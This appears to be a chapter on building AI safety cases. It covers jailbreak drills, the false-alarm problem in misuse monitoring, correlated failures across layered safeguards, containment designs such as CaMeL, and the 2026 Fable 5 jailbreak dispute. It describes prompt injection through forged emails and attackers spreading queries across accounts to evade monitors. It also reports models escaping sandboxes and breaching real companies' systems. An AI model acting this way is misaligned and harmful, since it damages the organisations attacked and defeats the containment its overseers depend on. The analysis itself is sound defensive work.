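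This test is a much better measure of repair than of detection. Red-teamers submit their answers for grading, so the developer learns of every success. A real attacker doesn't report successes, and the daily update does nothing about a jailbreak that no classifier, website or bounty hunter has revealed. In a stricter test, the developer would patch only the jailbreaks that its monitoring had found without help from the grader.

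Drills can test detection and response together. Clymer and colleagues recommend them in a footnote, as practice before release, but they should be a larger part of the evidence. In an unannounced drill, a contractor with an ordinary account could use a new jailbreak to collect harmless stand-ins for dangerous answers, while the developer measures how long its staff take to notice and cut off access.

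Nuclear security offers a model for reporting drill results. Sandia National Laboratories (2022) analyzed attacks on small reactors by four to eight intruders. In one scenario, a defense that relied on off-site responders succeeded 78 percent of the time against up to six intruders. The figure applies to a defined attacker and form of attack, and it shows that the defense sometimes fails. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 60 drills without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below 5 percent. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks that resemble the drills.

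### A hundred million conversations

Monitoring also has to find rare dangerous conversations among many harmless ones. Suppose the public assistant has 100 million conversations in a month, and one in a million is dangerous. Suppose also that a monitor detects 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It would raise 95 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 1,050 would be real.

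People tend to overlook that when an event is rare, most alarms for it may be false, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates the effect for a small computer network with a million log entries and two break-ins a day, where each break-in leaves ten entries. If a monitor caught every break-in and wrongly flagged one harmless entry in 100,000, about 66 percent of its alerts would be real. If it caught only 70 percent of the break-ins, that share would fall to 58 percent. But if it caught every break-in and wrongly flagged one harmless entry in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alerts would be real. Whether the person reading an alert can trust it therefore depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

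Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but research on operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. On the public assistant, 99.9 percent of alerts would be false.

Reviewing those 100,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about 100 full-time reviewers for the month. Each reviewer would see roughly one real case that month, among almost a thousand false alarms from students, novelists and curious people. With only 50 reviewers, half the alerts would still be unread at the end of the month, and under Sandia's rule those alerts would not count as detections.

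The response time should include the work that remains after a reviewer recognizes the real case. The reviewer has to read the rest of the account's history to judge how much the user already has, and find out how the jailbreak works so that engineers can patch it. Then someone must search other accounts for the same method, ban the users, and decide whether to call the police.

A second automated check, such as the stronger classifier behind Anthropic's probe, can reduce the alerts to a number that people can review. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the true alerts and only 1 percent of the false ones. About 86 true alerts and 1,000 false ones remain, so one in 13 is real. One person could read them all in a little over a month. But the system now misses 14 or 15 dangerous conversations instead of five.

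A developer should measure the second check's 1 percent false alarm rate on the first check's alerts, because a rate measured on general traffic is a poor guide to how the second check will perform on them. The harmless conversations it receives are ones the first check flagged by mistake, such as a lecturer's detailed questions about viruses, and these are probably harder to clear than ordinary ones. If the second check wrongly keeps 20 percent of them, the reviewers still face 20,000 false alerts.

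Anthropic's search of its contractors' exchanges suggests that much lower false-alarm rates are possible. Even if all 1,197 flags were false alarms, the rate would be about nine per million exchanges, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example. That would mean 900 false alerts a month, which one reviewer could handle. But a monitor can also achieve a low rate by missing more dangerous conversations, and the developer can't tell from the number of flags how many it missed. The developer could estimate this by planting dangerous test conversations in the traffic and counting how many the monitor flags.

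Another remedy is to judge accounts instead of single conversations. If the 100 million conversations come from 10 million users with ten each, and false alarms are independent, only about one innocent user will trigger three or more alerts, while an attacker with ten dangerous conversations almost certainly will. In practice, some innocent users would trigger repeated false alarms, such as a virology student who asks about viruses every week, but the method would still remove most of the alerts that occur by chance.

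Waiting for more alerts also uses up time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this trade-off for computer networks, where acting on every alert is expensive and ignoring alerts makes the monitor useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" that specify how to respond to alerts. For the public assistant, a developer can safely wait for a third alert only if three dangerous conversations still leave the novice far from a weapon.

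### Layers that fail together

A developer with a classifier, a monitor and later review will want to multiply their miss rates. If each misses 5 percent of attacks and they fail independently, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all three (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

Nuclear engineers stopped making this calculation without a correction for common causes. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes several methods, of which the simplest is the beta-factor model. It divides each part's failures into those the part suffers alone and a share β that strikes every part at once. For three layers that each miss a fraction Q, the chance that all of them miss is

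((1 − β) × Q)³ + β × Q

If Q is 5 percent and β is a tenth, the first term is about one in 11,000 and the second is one in 200. The shared cause accounts for almost all of the risk. A fourth layer with the same shared weakness would still leave a risk of about one in 200, so the developer would gain more by finding out what the layers have in common.

The NRC's own models use a more detailed method that draws on past failures to estimate how often one, two or three parts fail at once. Suppose that among 100 recorded failures of the assistant's layers, 80 affected one layer, 15 affected two and five affected all three. If each layer still misses 5 percent, the handbook's formula gives a joint miss rate of about one in 330. More than four-fifths of that rate comes from the five failures that affected every layer. The regulator can use this method because it has records of 341 common-cause events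 from 1989 to 2021. AI developers have no comparable shared record, so for now they would have to choose a cautious β and justify it.

Using different kinds of equipment helps less than one might expect. The handbook mentions a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where the packing failed in backup water pumps driven by electric motors and in at least one driven by a turbine. The pumps had similar parts despite their different drives.

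Software has the same problem, even when its programmers work separately. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. In a million tests, six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99 percent of the time.

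Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight versions failed. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, leading different people to make mistakes in the same places. They caution that their result covers only one application. It shows that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure rates implies, but doesn't prove that such systems are useless.

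AI safeguards can repeat this pattern. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured it for checks that approve or block an agent's actions before they happen, as an email agent's safeguards might. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent. Together they would have missed 1.1 percent if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2 percent. A layer of fixed rules that missed 13.4 percent, combined with one AI judge, missed 1.3 percent, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent.

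The value of a monitoring layer depends on what the other layers miss, which its own accuracy score doesn't measure. A developer that already has one AI judge may therefore gain more from a set of plain rules than from another AI judge, even if the second judge is more accurate. Yang found that an extra package of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that three AI judges together had missed.

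The judges in Yang's study sometimes referred an action to a human instead of deciding, so Yang counted the results twice, once with referrals as catches and once with them as misses. Five of the study's conclusions reversed between the two counts. A safety case should count a referral as a catch only if someone will read it in time.

No attacker adapted to the checks in Yang's study, so the near-independence it reports is optimistic for a system under attack. The rule layer missed 52.9 percent of actions from an unfamiliar field, even though no one was trying to fool it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) recounts how researchers have defeated layered AI safeguards as a whole. In the paper's own tests of seven safeguards on older open models, measuring each one separately made the combination look stronger than it was.

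Testing can't easily support the claim of one in 8,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 24,000 realistic attacks with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument at NASA about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. A reviewer should ask for attacks on the complete system and a list of everything the layers share, including training data, underlying models, staff and settings. Anthropic, for instance, built its stronger classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, a relative of the models it protects. That may be harmless, but the developer should test whether the same prompts defeat both. The contractor incident had a much simpler common cause, a single setting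 that turned off both the blocking and the logging.

### Where the claim fails

Some harms happen too fast for any response. GAO staff obtained each of their attack plans in under 12 hours, so if a monitor's alerts had waited a day for someone to read them, the response would have come too late.

The email agent can cause harm within seconds of reading a stranger's message. If it forwards a contract, a reviewer who notices an hour later can't get it back. Monitoring could still protect other customers, but an attacker can send the same message to 10,000 people at once, and their agents may all read it within minutes. The developer could add a delay, as the nuclear planners did, for example by holding every message to a new address for an hour. The claim would then depend on someone checking the held messages within that hour.

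Attackers can also spread their work across accounts. Three alerts on one account may trigger an investigation, while one alert on each of 30 accounts looks like ordinary noise. *Anthropic's Two-Front War* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using more than 24,000 fake accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. The companies were allegedly copying Claude's abilities. A novice would struggle to open thousands of accounts but might manage ten on a modest budget. A safety case that counts alerts per account therefore also needs evidence that the developer can link accounts run by the same person.

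An attacker who divides work among several companies' assistants is harder to detect, because each company sees only its own part. The attacker could ask one assistant about equipment and another about technique, and each company might see nothing alarming. Anthropic shares information about the misuse it finds with industry partners, but this helps only after at least one company has enough evidence to suspect the attacker.

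Later review is impossible for a service that keeps no records. After its logging failed, Anthropic could check whether contractors had misused the gap only because the raw transcripts still existed. Customers can have good reasons to want their conversations deleted at once, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. In those cases, the safety case has to rely on live checks and on knowing who the customers are.

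Monitoring gives no protection against people who run a model on their own computers, whether the developer released its weights (the files needed to run it) or someone stole them. The developer can neither see how they use the model nor withdraw it.

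## Containment: limiting what a broken component can do

Monitoring is usually too slow to stop the email agent from leaking a contract. The agent's developer can instead assume that some message will fool the model, and argue that the agent still can't do much damage. This argument depends on containment, which means limits on a component's access and powers that hold even if an attacker fully controls the component.

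Containment leaves a reviewer much less to examine. Nobody can test a model on every possible email, but the software around it is ordinary code that can do only a few things. Suppose the agent has five tools, which search, read, draft, send and delete mail, and all that matters for each tool is whether a stranger influenced the request and whether private data is involved. That makes 20 cases, and the reviewer can check them all. The reviewer doesn't need a jailbreak, because a short program can take the model's place and attempt every forbidden action.

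### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives the owner's request but never the mail, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, connects the two models and is the only part that can use the tools.

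Suppose the owner writes, "Send Dana the contract, at the address in her last email."

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program that finds Dana's last email, extracts the address, fetches the contract and sends it. The model writes this plan before any part of the system opens the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and asks the quarantined model which address it contains.
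3. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. The interpreter fetches the contract, whose tag lists the owner and Dana's known address as its permitted readers.
5. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that compares the tags and allows or denies the action. If the new address isn't among the contract's permitted readers, the contract stays where it is.

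Separating the two models protects the plan but not the data. If a stranger's email contains an order to forward every invoice, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't send anything or add a step. However, a forged email from "Dana" could supply the attacker's address, and a correct plan would then send the contract there. The tags and policies exist to stop this.

If the interpreter, tags and policies are all correct, no email can add a step to the plan or send the contract to someone the policy excludes. This is close to the robustness guarantee that nobody can give for the model itself. The developer can give it because it covers only the agent's actions, not the model's judgment. An attacker can still corrupt the data values, so the agent might tell its owner that a meeting has moved to Thursday when it hasn't. The design also can't safely handle a request such as "do whatever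 Dana's email asks", because the author of the email would then write the plan.

### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a standard test in which agents do tasks such as answering mail and paying bills, and some of the material they read contains injected instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks alone and found a much larger drop, with half as many tasks completed when the policy checks were on as when they were off.

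*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL also took significantly longer than simple filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), a rival design, partly because it writes a whole program where other agents only choose a tool. A reviewer should ask for the usefulness score with every check on, since the safety claim applies only to that configuration. The score also matters because an owner who finds that half the tasks fail will look for a way to turn the checks off.

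CaMeL's data tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that private information can escape by routes the tags don't cover, including one through the ordinary code around the interpreter. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and its designers called formalizing it a crucial direction for further work.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to prove a property called noninterference. For private data, this means roughly that changing a secret can't change the probability of anything an outsider sees, as long as the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent runs. It also applies to the actual interpreter that calls the model.

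The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Those two failures may be consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the software enforces the labels and policies. The developer still has to choose labels and policies that rule out every harmful action.

Any usable agent also needs exceptions, such as when the owner confirms a new address. In Garby and colleagues' language, each exception is an explicit command that an auditor can find and question. Another design, FIDES, has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, because each one reveals little. But 30 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one account number out of a billion, so a developer that allows this exception should limit how often the agent can use it.

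Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds a check on the plan before it runs. CaMeL checks each action only just before the agent takes it, so a long job may fail at the last step. It also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole job, such as "file a copy before finishing". CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path the program could take, and a tool called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. The researchers deliberately made the map conservative about loops, so the checker may reject some safe plans.

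### Simpler rules for existing agents

Few developers will rebuild an agent around CaMeL, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that they can apply to an existing design. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's main example is an email agent, which can follow the rule in three ways:

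| What the agent gives up | How it works | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | A trusted sender forwards a stranger's text |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the owner's mail | Little, but it is hardly an email agent |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or the owner approves each draft | The owner approves without reading |

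Only the last option suits this email agent, because its job includes reading strangers' mail. The rule is coarser than CaMeL because it applies to the whole session. Once the agent has read one stranger's email, every message to a new recipient needs approval. CaMeL tags individual values, so the owner can still choose a contract and a recipient and ask the agent to send it, even with spam in the same inbox.

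The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published similar advice in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The article compares prompt injection with an old attack on databases, in which people typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data separately. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and advises organizations to treat it as a risk that remains after every precaution. Organizations that can't tolerate that risk may have to do without a language model.

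David C's most useful advice for a safety case is to estimate the damage by assuming that the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has. The developer should limit those tools with ordinary software, not with another model. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

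This is stricter than the Rule of Two. A stranger can't search the owner's mail, so an agent that has just read a stranger's message shouldn't be able to either. Meta would allow the search as long as the agent couldn't send the results without approval. If the owner approves drafts carelessly, the stricter rule still protects the contract, because the agent never had it. But the agent also couldn't look up earlier correspondence to answer a new customer's question, which many owners want an agent to do.

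### Evidence for a containment claim

The simplest evidence is a list of everything the agent can reach. The auditor should compile it from the live system, because a design document shows only what the developer intended. The credential that lets the agent read mail may also let it delete the whole mailbox, even if the product never uses that permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there.

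Isolation tests show whether the limits work. A short program can stand in for the model and try to send a private file to an unknown address, change a policy or connect to a forbidden website. These tests are much stronger evidence than a low attack success rate, because they don't depend on the testers' skill at fooling a model. The results apply only to the configuration tested, so the developer should rerun the tests after every change.

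Some parts of the surrounding code receive input that an attacker controls. Tests can't cover every possible input, but a machine-checked proof can. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verified the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

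If the email agent used one of these libraries to open attachments, a proof of this kind could rule out a whole class of attacks, whatever the attacker put in the file. This would be a robustness guarantee for a narrow property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the specified entry points and doesn't show that the libraries have no other bugs. The proof also wouldn't prevent the agent from sending a contract to the wrong person, which it could do without crashing.

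The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor, but most commercial servers use other processors. Proofs for the more common x86 processors are harder because the instruction set is harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux from start to finish. It applies to the machine code itself, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate it.

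For the email agent, the most valuable proof would cover the interpreter and the policy checks, since every action has to pass through them. This is realistic. Garby and colleagues have already proved their interpreter correct, and seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, has a proof that it does what its specification requires. The seL4 proof took years of expert work, but AI has made proofs much less work to write.

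### What a proof leaves out

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. People still have to judge whether the definitions match the real program and whether the theorem expresses what they want.

Suppose a developer proves that the email agent never sends private data to an untrusted recipient. If a bug labels every recipient as trusted, the theorem is still true but provides no protection. Tolmach and Klaus give a mathematical example of the same fault. An AI tool was translating a false claim with the premise 3ˣ = 5 into formal language, and it added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies the premise, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a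 benchmark in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software. The descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

Experts make mistakes in formal verification too. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported that the formal specification of an encryption library from the company Cryspen had described a different calculation from the official US standard since August 2024. Checking the code against the specification could have revealed the mismatch, but the developers had told the proof tool to accept that part without checking it, while a status page listed it as verified. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen wrote that developers should be precise about such guarantees and that the company had begun revising its documentation.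 A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every step that a proof assumes.

The proof may also depend on unproved software. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz testing a verified compression program exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needed to run.

Wrong permissions can defeat containment even when the software works correctly. Suppose the policy trusts everyone in the owner's address book, and the mail program automatically adds anyone who writes. A stranger then becomes a trusted recipient by sending one email. No proof about the interpreter would reveal this, because the interpreter is following its policy. An auditor could find it by writing to the agent from a new address and checking what the agent is then allowed to send back.

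The owner's approval is the hardest part to verify. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. If the agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the owner will see a bad one about every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Asking only about new recipients might reduce this to two requests a day, which the owner would be more likely to read. The developer can test whether owners catch bad requests by occasionally inserting a harmless draft with an obviously wrong recipient and counting how many approve it. Without this test, a reviewer shouldn't give the approval step much weight.

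### Models that got out

Several AI models escaped from isolated environments, or sandboxes, in 2026. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to leave its test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), a day before announcing the breach, OpenAI described a separate escape in which a pre-release model posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused the model.

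Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had reached the internet during outside companies' tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In August, Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had also attacked real people and organizations during tests at the UK AI Security Institute. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. We can't calculate a failure rate from that number without knowing how many times the models ran.

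The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic undermine a containment claim in different ways. Anthropic's models got online because a configuration error left the environment less isolated than its operators believed. A developer can guard against this with a simple program inside the sandbox that keeps trying to reach the internet and raises an alarm if it succeeds. The OpenAI escape used an unknown vulnerability, which this program would not have caught because the barrier would have passed the test until a model found the flaw. Proving the barrier's code correct would help there, as would keeping valuable credentials out of the sandbox so that an escaped model gains less.

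The Hugging Face breach also weakens one of the main arguments for containment, that the developer can ignore the attacker's skill. If the model can find unknown flaws in the software around it, its own hacking ability belongs in the threat model. An attacker with no technical knowledge could in principle use that ability by getting the model to cooperate. A containment case for one model may therefore not hold for a more capable successor, even if the surrounding code stays the same.

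The email agent is easier to contain than the models taking cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's incidents, because it can only ask an interpreter to use five tools and cannot run its own code. If the developer adds a tool that runs code, the 20 cases no longer describe what the agent can do, and the auditor must also examine the sandbox.

### When the answer is the harm

Containment does very little for the public assistant. A sandbox can stop it from sending mail or entering other computers, but the assistant's purpose is to answer the user, and instructions for a biological weapon are harmful as soon as the user has them. CaMeL wouldn't help either, because it protects an honest user from strangers and treats the user's request as trusted, while the assistant's safety case concerns a dishonest user.

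The nearest equivalent is to limit who may use the model. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that Anthropic was keeping its Mythos-class models from the public because no company, including Anthropic, had developed safeguards to prevent serious misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, the company has a Cyber Verification Program that lets approved security professionals use its models for legitimate work. For these users, the developer replaces a claim about the safeguards with a claim about the vetting, and the vetting claim needs its own evidence.

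The harm from misuse depends on how skilled the malicious users are as well as how many there are. Suppose an open assistant has a million users, 100 of whom want to misuse it. A restricted version gets 10,000 applicants, 20 of them malicious, and vetting rejects 90 percent of those 20. That leaves two malicious users, 50 times fewer than on the open version. But if both are trained professionals, each ten times as likely to succeed as a typical attacker on the open version, expected harm falls only fivefold. Vetting that requires professional credentials keeps out most novices but leaves the people who could do the most with the answers.

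There is little public evidence of how often such programs admit the wrong people. A developer could measure the rate by paying testers to apply with false identities and invented employers. By the rule of three, 60 rejections in a row would support a claim that fewer than 5 percent of similar applications succeed. This test wouldn't cover a real scientist with a clean record and bad intentions, whose documents would all be genuine. The developer also has to show that approved users can't share or lose their access. The contractors who used a misplaced key to reach Mythos Preview didn't have to pass any vetting for it.

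Restricted access makes monitoring easier. If 10,000 users each have ten conversations a month, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of conversations would raise about 100 false alerts a month, compared with 10,000 on the open assistant with its million users. One person could read the 100 flagged conversations in two or three days. That reviewer would also know each user's name and employer, and could call to ask what the work was for.

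## When a safeguard is broken after release

Sooner or later, someone will report a jailbreak for the public assistant. Whether the report refutes the safety case depends on what the developer claimed.

If the developer claimed that nobody could break the safeguards, one working jailbreak refutes the claim, however much effort it took. If the developer claimed that it would catch breaks in time, the claim fails if a jailbreak kept working for longer than the safety case allowed, even if nobody used it for harm. For the email agent, a containment claim still holds no matter how many messages fool the model, but it fails once a message gets private mail past the limits.

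A claim about how much effort an attack takes is harder to judge because it already allows for some breaks. Suppose the assistant's developer claims that a break takes an average of 1,000 hours. After release, 2,000 people each try for up to five hours, or about 10,000 hours in total, so the developer should expect about ten breaks. Each successful attacker will have spent five hours or less, so a headline about someone breaking the safeguards in an afternoon would be consistent with the claim. Twenty breaks would be much harder to explain. If the claim is true and every hour of attack is equally likely to succeed, the chance of 20 or more is about one in 300. The developer can't see how long people worked on failed attempts, but it can roughly estimate this from the requests its classifiers blocked.

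If a safety case claims that a safeguard takes substantial resources to break, a narrow jailbreak that took such resources to find and that its finder keeps private is consistent with the claim. A jailbreak counts against the claim if the attacker in the threat model has the resources to find it, if it is broad enough that one success provides most of the answers an attacker needs, or if its finder shares it.

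### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models off the market. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program.

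Anthropic had not claimed that Fable 5 was unbreakable. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes the company's view that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the model card, Anthropic's published account of its testing, disclosed a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute. Its experts developed the jailbreak within hours for single exchanges and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

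Amazon researchers then found another way past the safeguards. Anthropic says that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that they were mainly about such demonstrations, which security teams also use to understand and fix flaws.

On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. According to CNAS, the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and this was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

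The administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the evidence was only verbal. These phrases describe the jailbreak's source and breadth, but not how much effort it took or how dangerous the material it obtained was.

Outside criticism came mainly from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request. Techzine reports that she was the only outside expert to have read them, and that she concluded no jailbreak had occurred. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy because it took only a three-word request. The two accounts differ mostly over what to call a jailbreak. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes her explanation that the researchers used code with known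 or deliberately planted flaws and needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing repairs. She argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing code. She and others asked the Commerce Secretary in an open letter to lift the export controls, and Techzine reports that more than a hundred experts wanted them withdrawn.

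Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same things. It reports that many, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight, could write the one exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little. They are weaker evidence about what else the same method could have obtained, because known and planted flaws may be easy for any model to find. A stricter test would apply the method to flaws that weaker models miss and use Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, as the upper limit. Suppose that out of 100 difficult flaws, Opus 4.8 finds 10 and Mythos 5 finds 60. If the jailbroken Fable 5 finds 12, the jailbreak has unlocked 4 percent of the extra ability that the safeguards block (2 of 50 flaws). If it finds 55, the jailbreak has unlocked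 90 percent. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, and a reviewer could use this percentage to check that claim.

Anthropic also argues that the jailbreak was minor because it unlocked only requests within Fable 5's safety margin, which are blocked as a precaution. Such a jailbreak doesn't refute a claim about dangerous requests, but the developer has to say in advance which requests are dangerous. Anthropic published its detailed list only after Fable 5 had returned. The list classes finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other tools can already find them. It makes no such exception for developing exploits, which it places among the high-risk uses that the classifiers should block. By that wording, the exploit demonstration looks like something the safeguards were supposed to stop, even though weaker models could write the exploit too.

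To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but with too little detail to help an attacker. If those answers were useful, the 99 percent figure would be less reassuring, because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The 99 percent figure also covers only the reported technique, so a reviewer can't use it to judge how well the classifier handles variations.

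The new classifier used for the repair flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. On July 2, the day after Fable 5 returned, Moussouris argued in a post that defenders were still losing time.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, so a reviewer would want CAISI's own account of what it tried and for how long. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days off the market.

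Before release, Anthropic claimed that jailbreaks would either be narrow or require very large resources. Amazon's finding required few resources, so the claim holds only if the finding was also narrow. The published evidence suggests it was, but can't settle the question without a test on harder flaws.

### A scale for grading jailbreaks

During the suspension, the company and the government had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to score flaws in ordinary software.

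The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts | It gives nothing beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | It works for many targets or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
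| Discoverability | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak may help even an expert hacker but require great skill with language models, or it may require little such skill but give an expert hacker little help.

The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores suits this scale because the risk from a jailbreak is roughly the help it gives each attacker multiplied by the number of attackers who can use it. If each score is roughly the logarithm of a risk factor, adding the scores multiplies the factors.

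The scorer may raise the level afterwards but may not lower it. Anthropic's possible reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, and a weakness that will take a long time to repair. The ban on lowering the level makes it harder for a developer to play down an inconvenient result. But a zero for capability gain ends the scoring at CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes, so a developer that wants a low level only has to argue successfully that there was no capability gain.

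The severity of Amazon's finding depends heavily on its score for capability gain. If a scorer accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, that score is zero and the finding is rated informational. If the scorer gives it even one point, the other axes count too, and discoverability would be high because the press printed the request within days.

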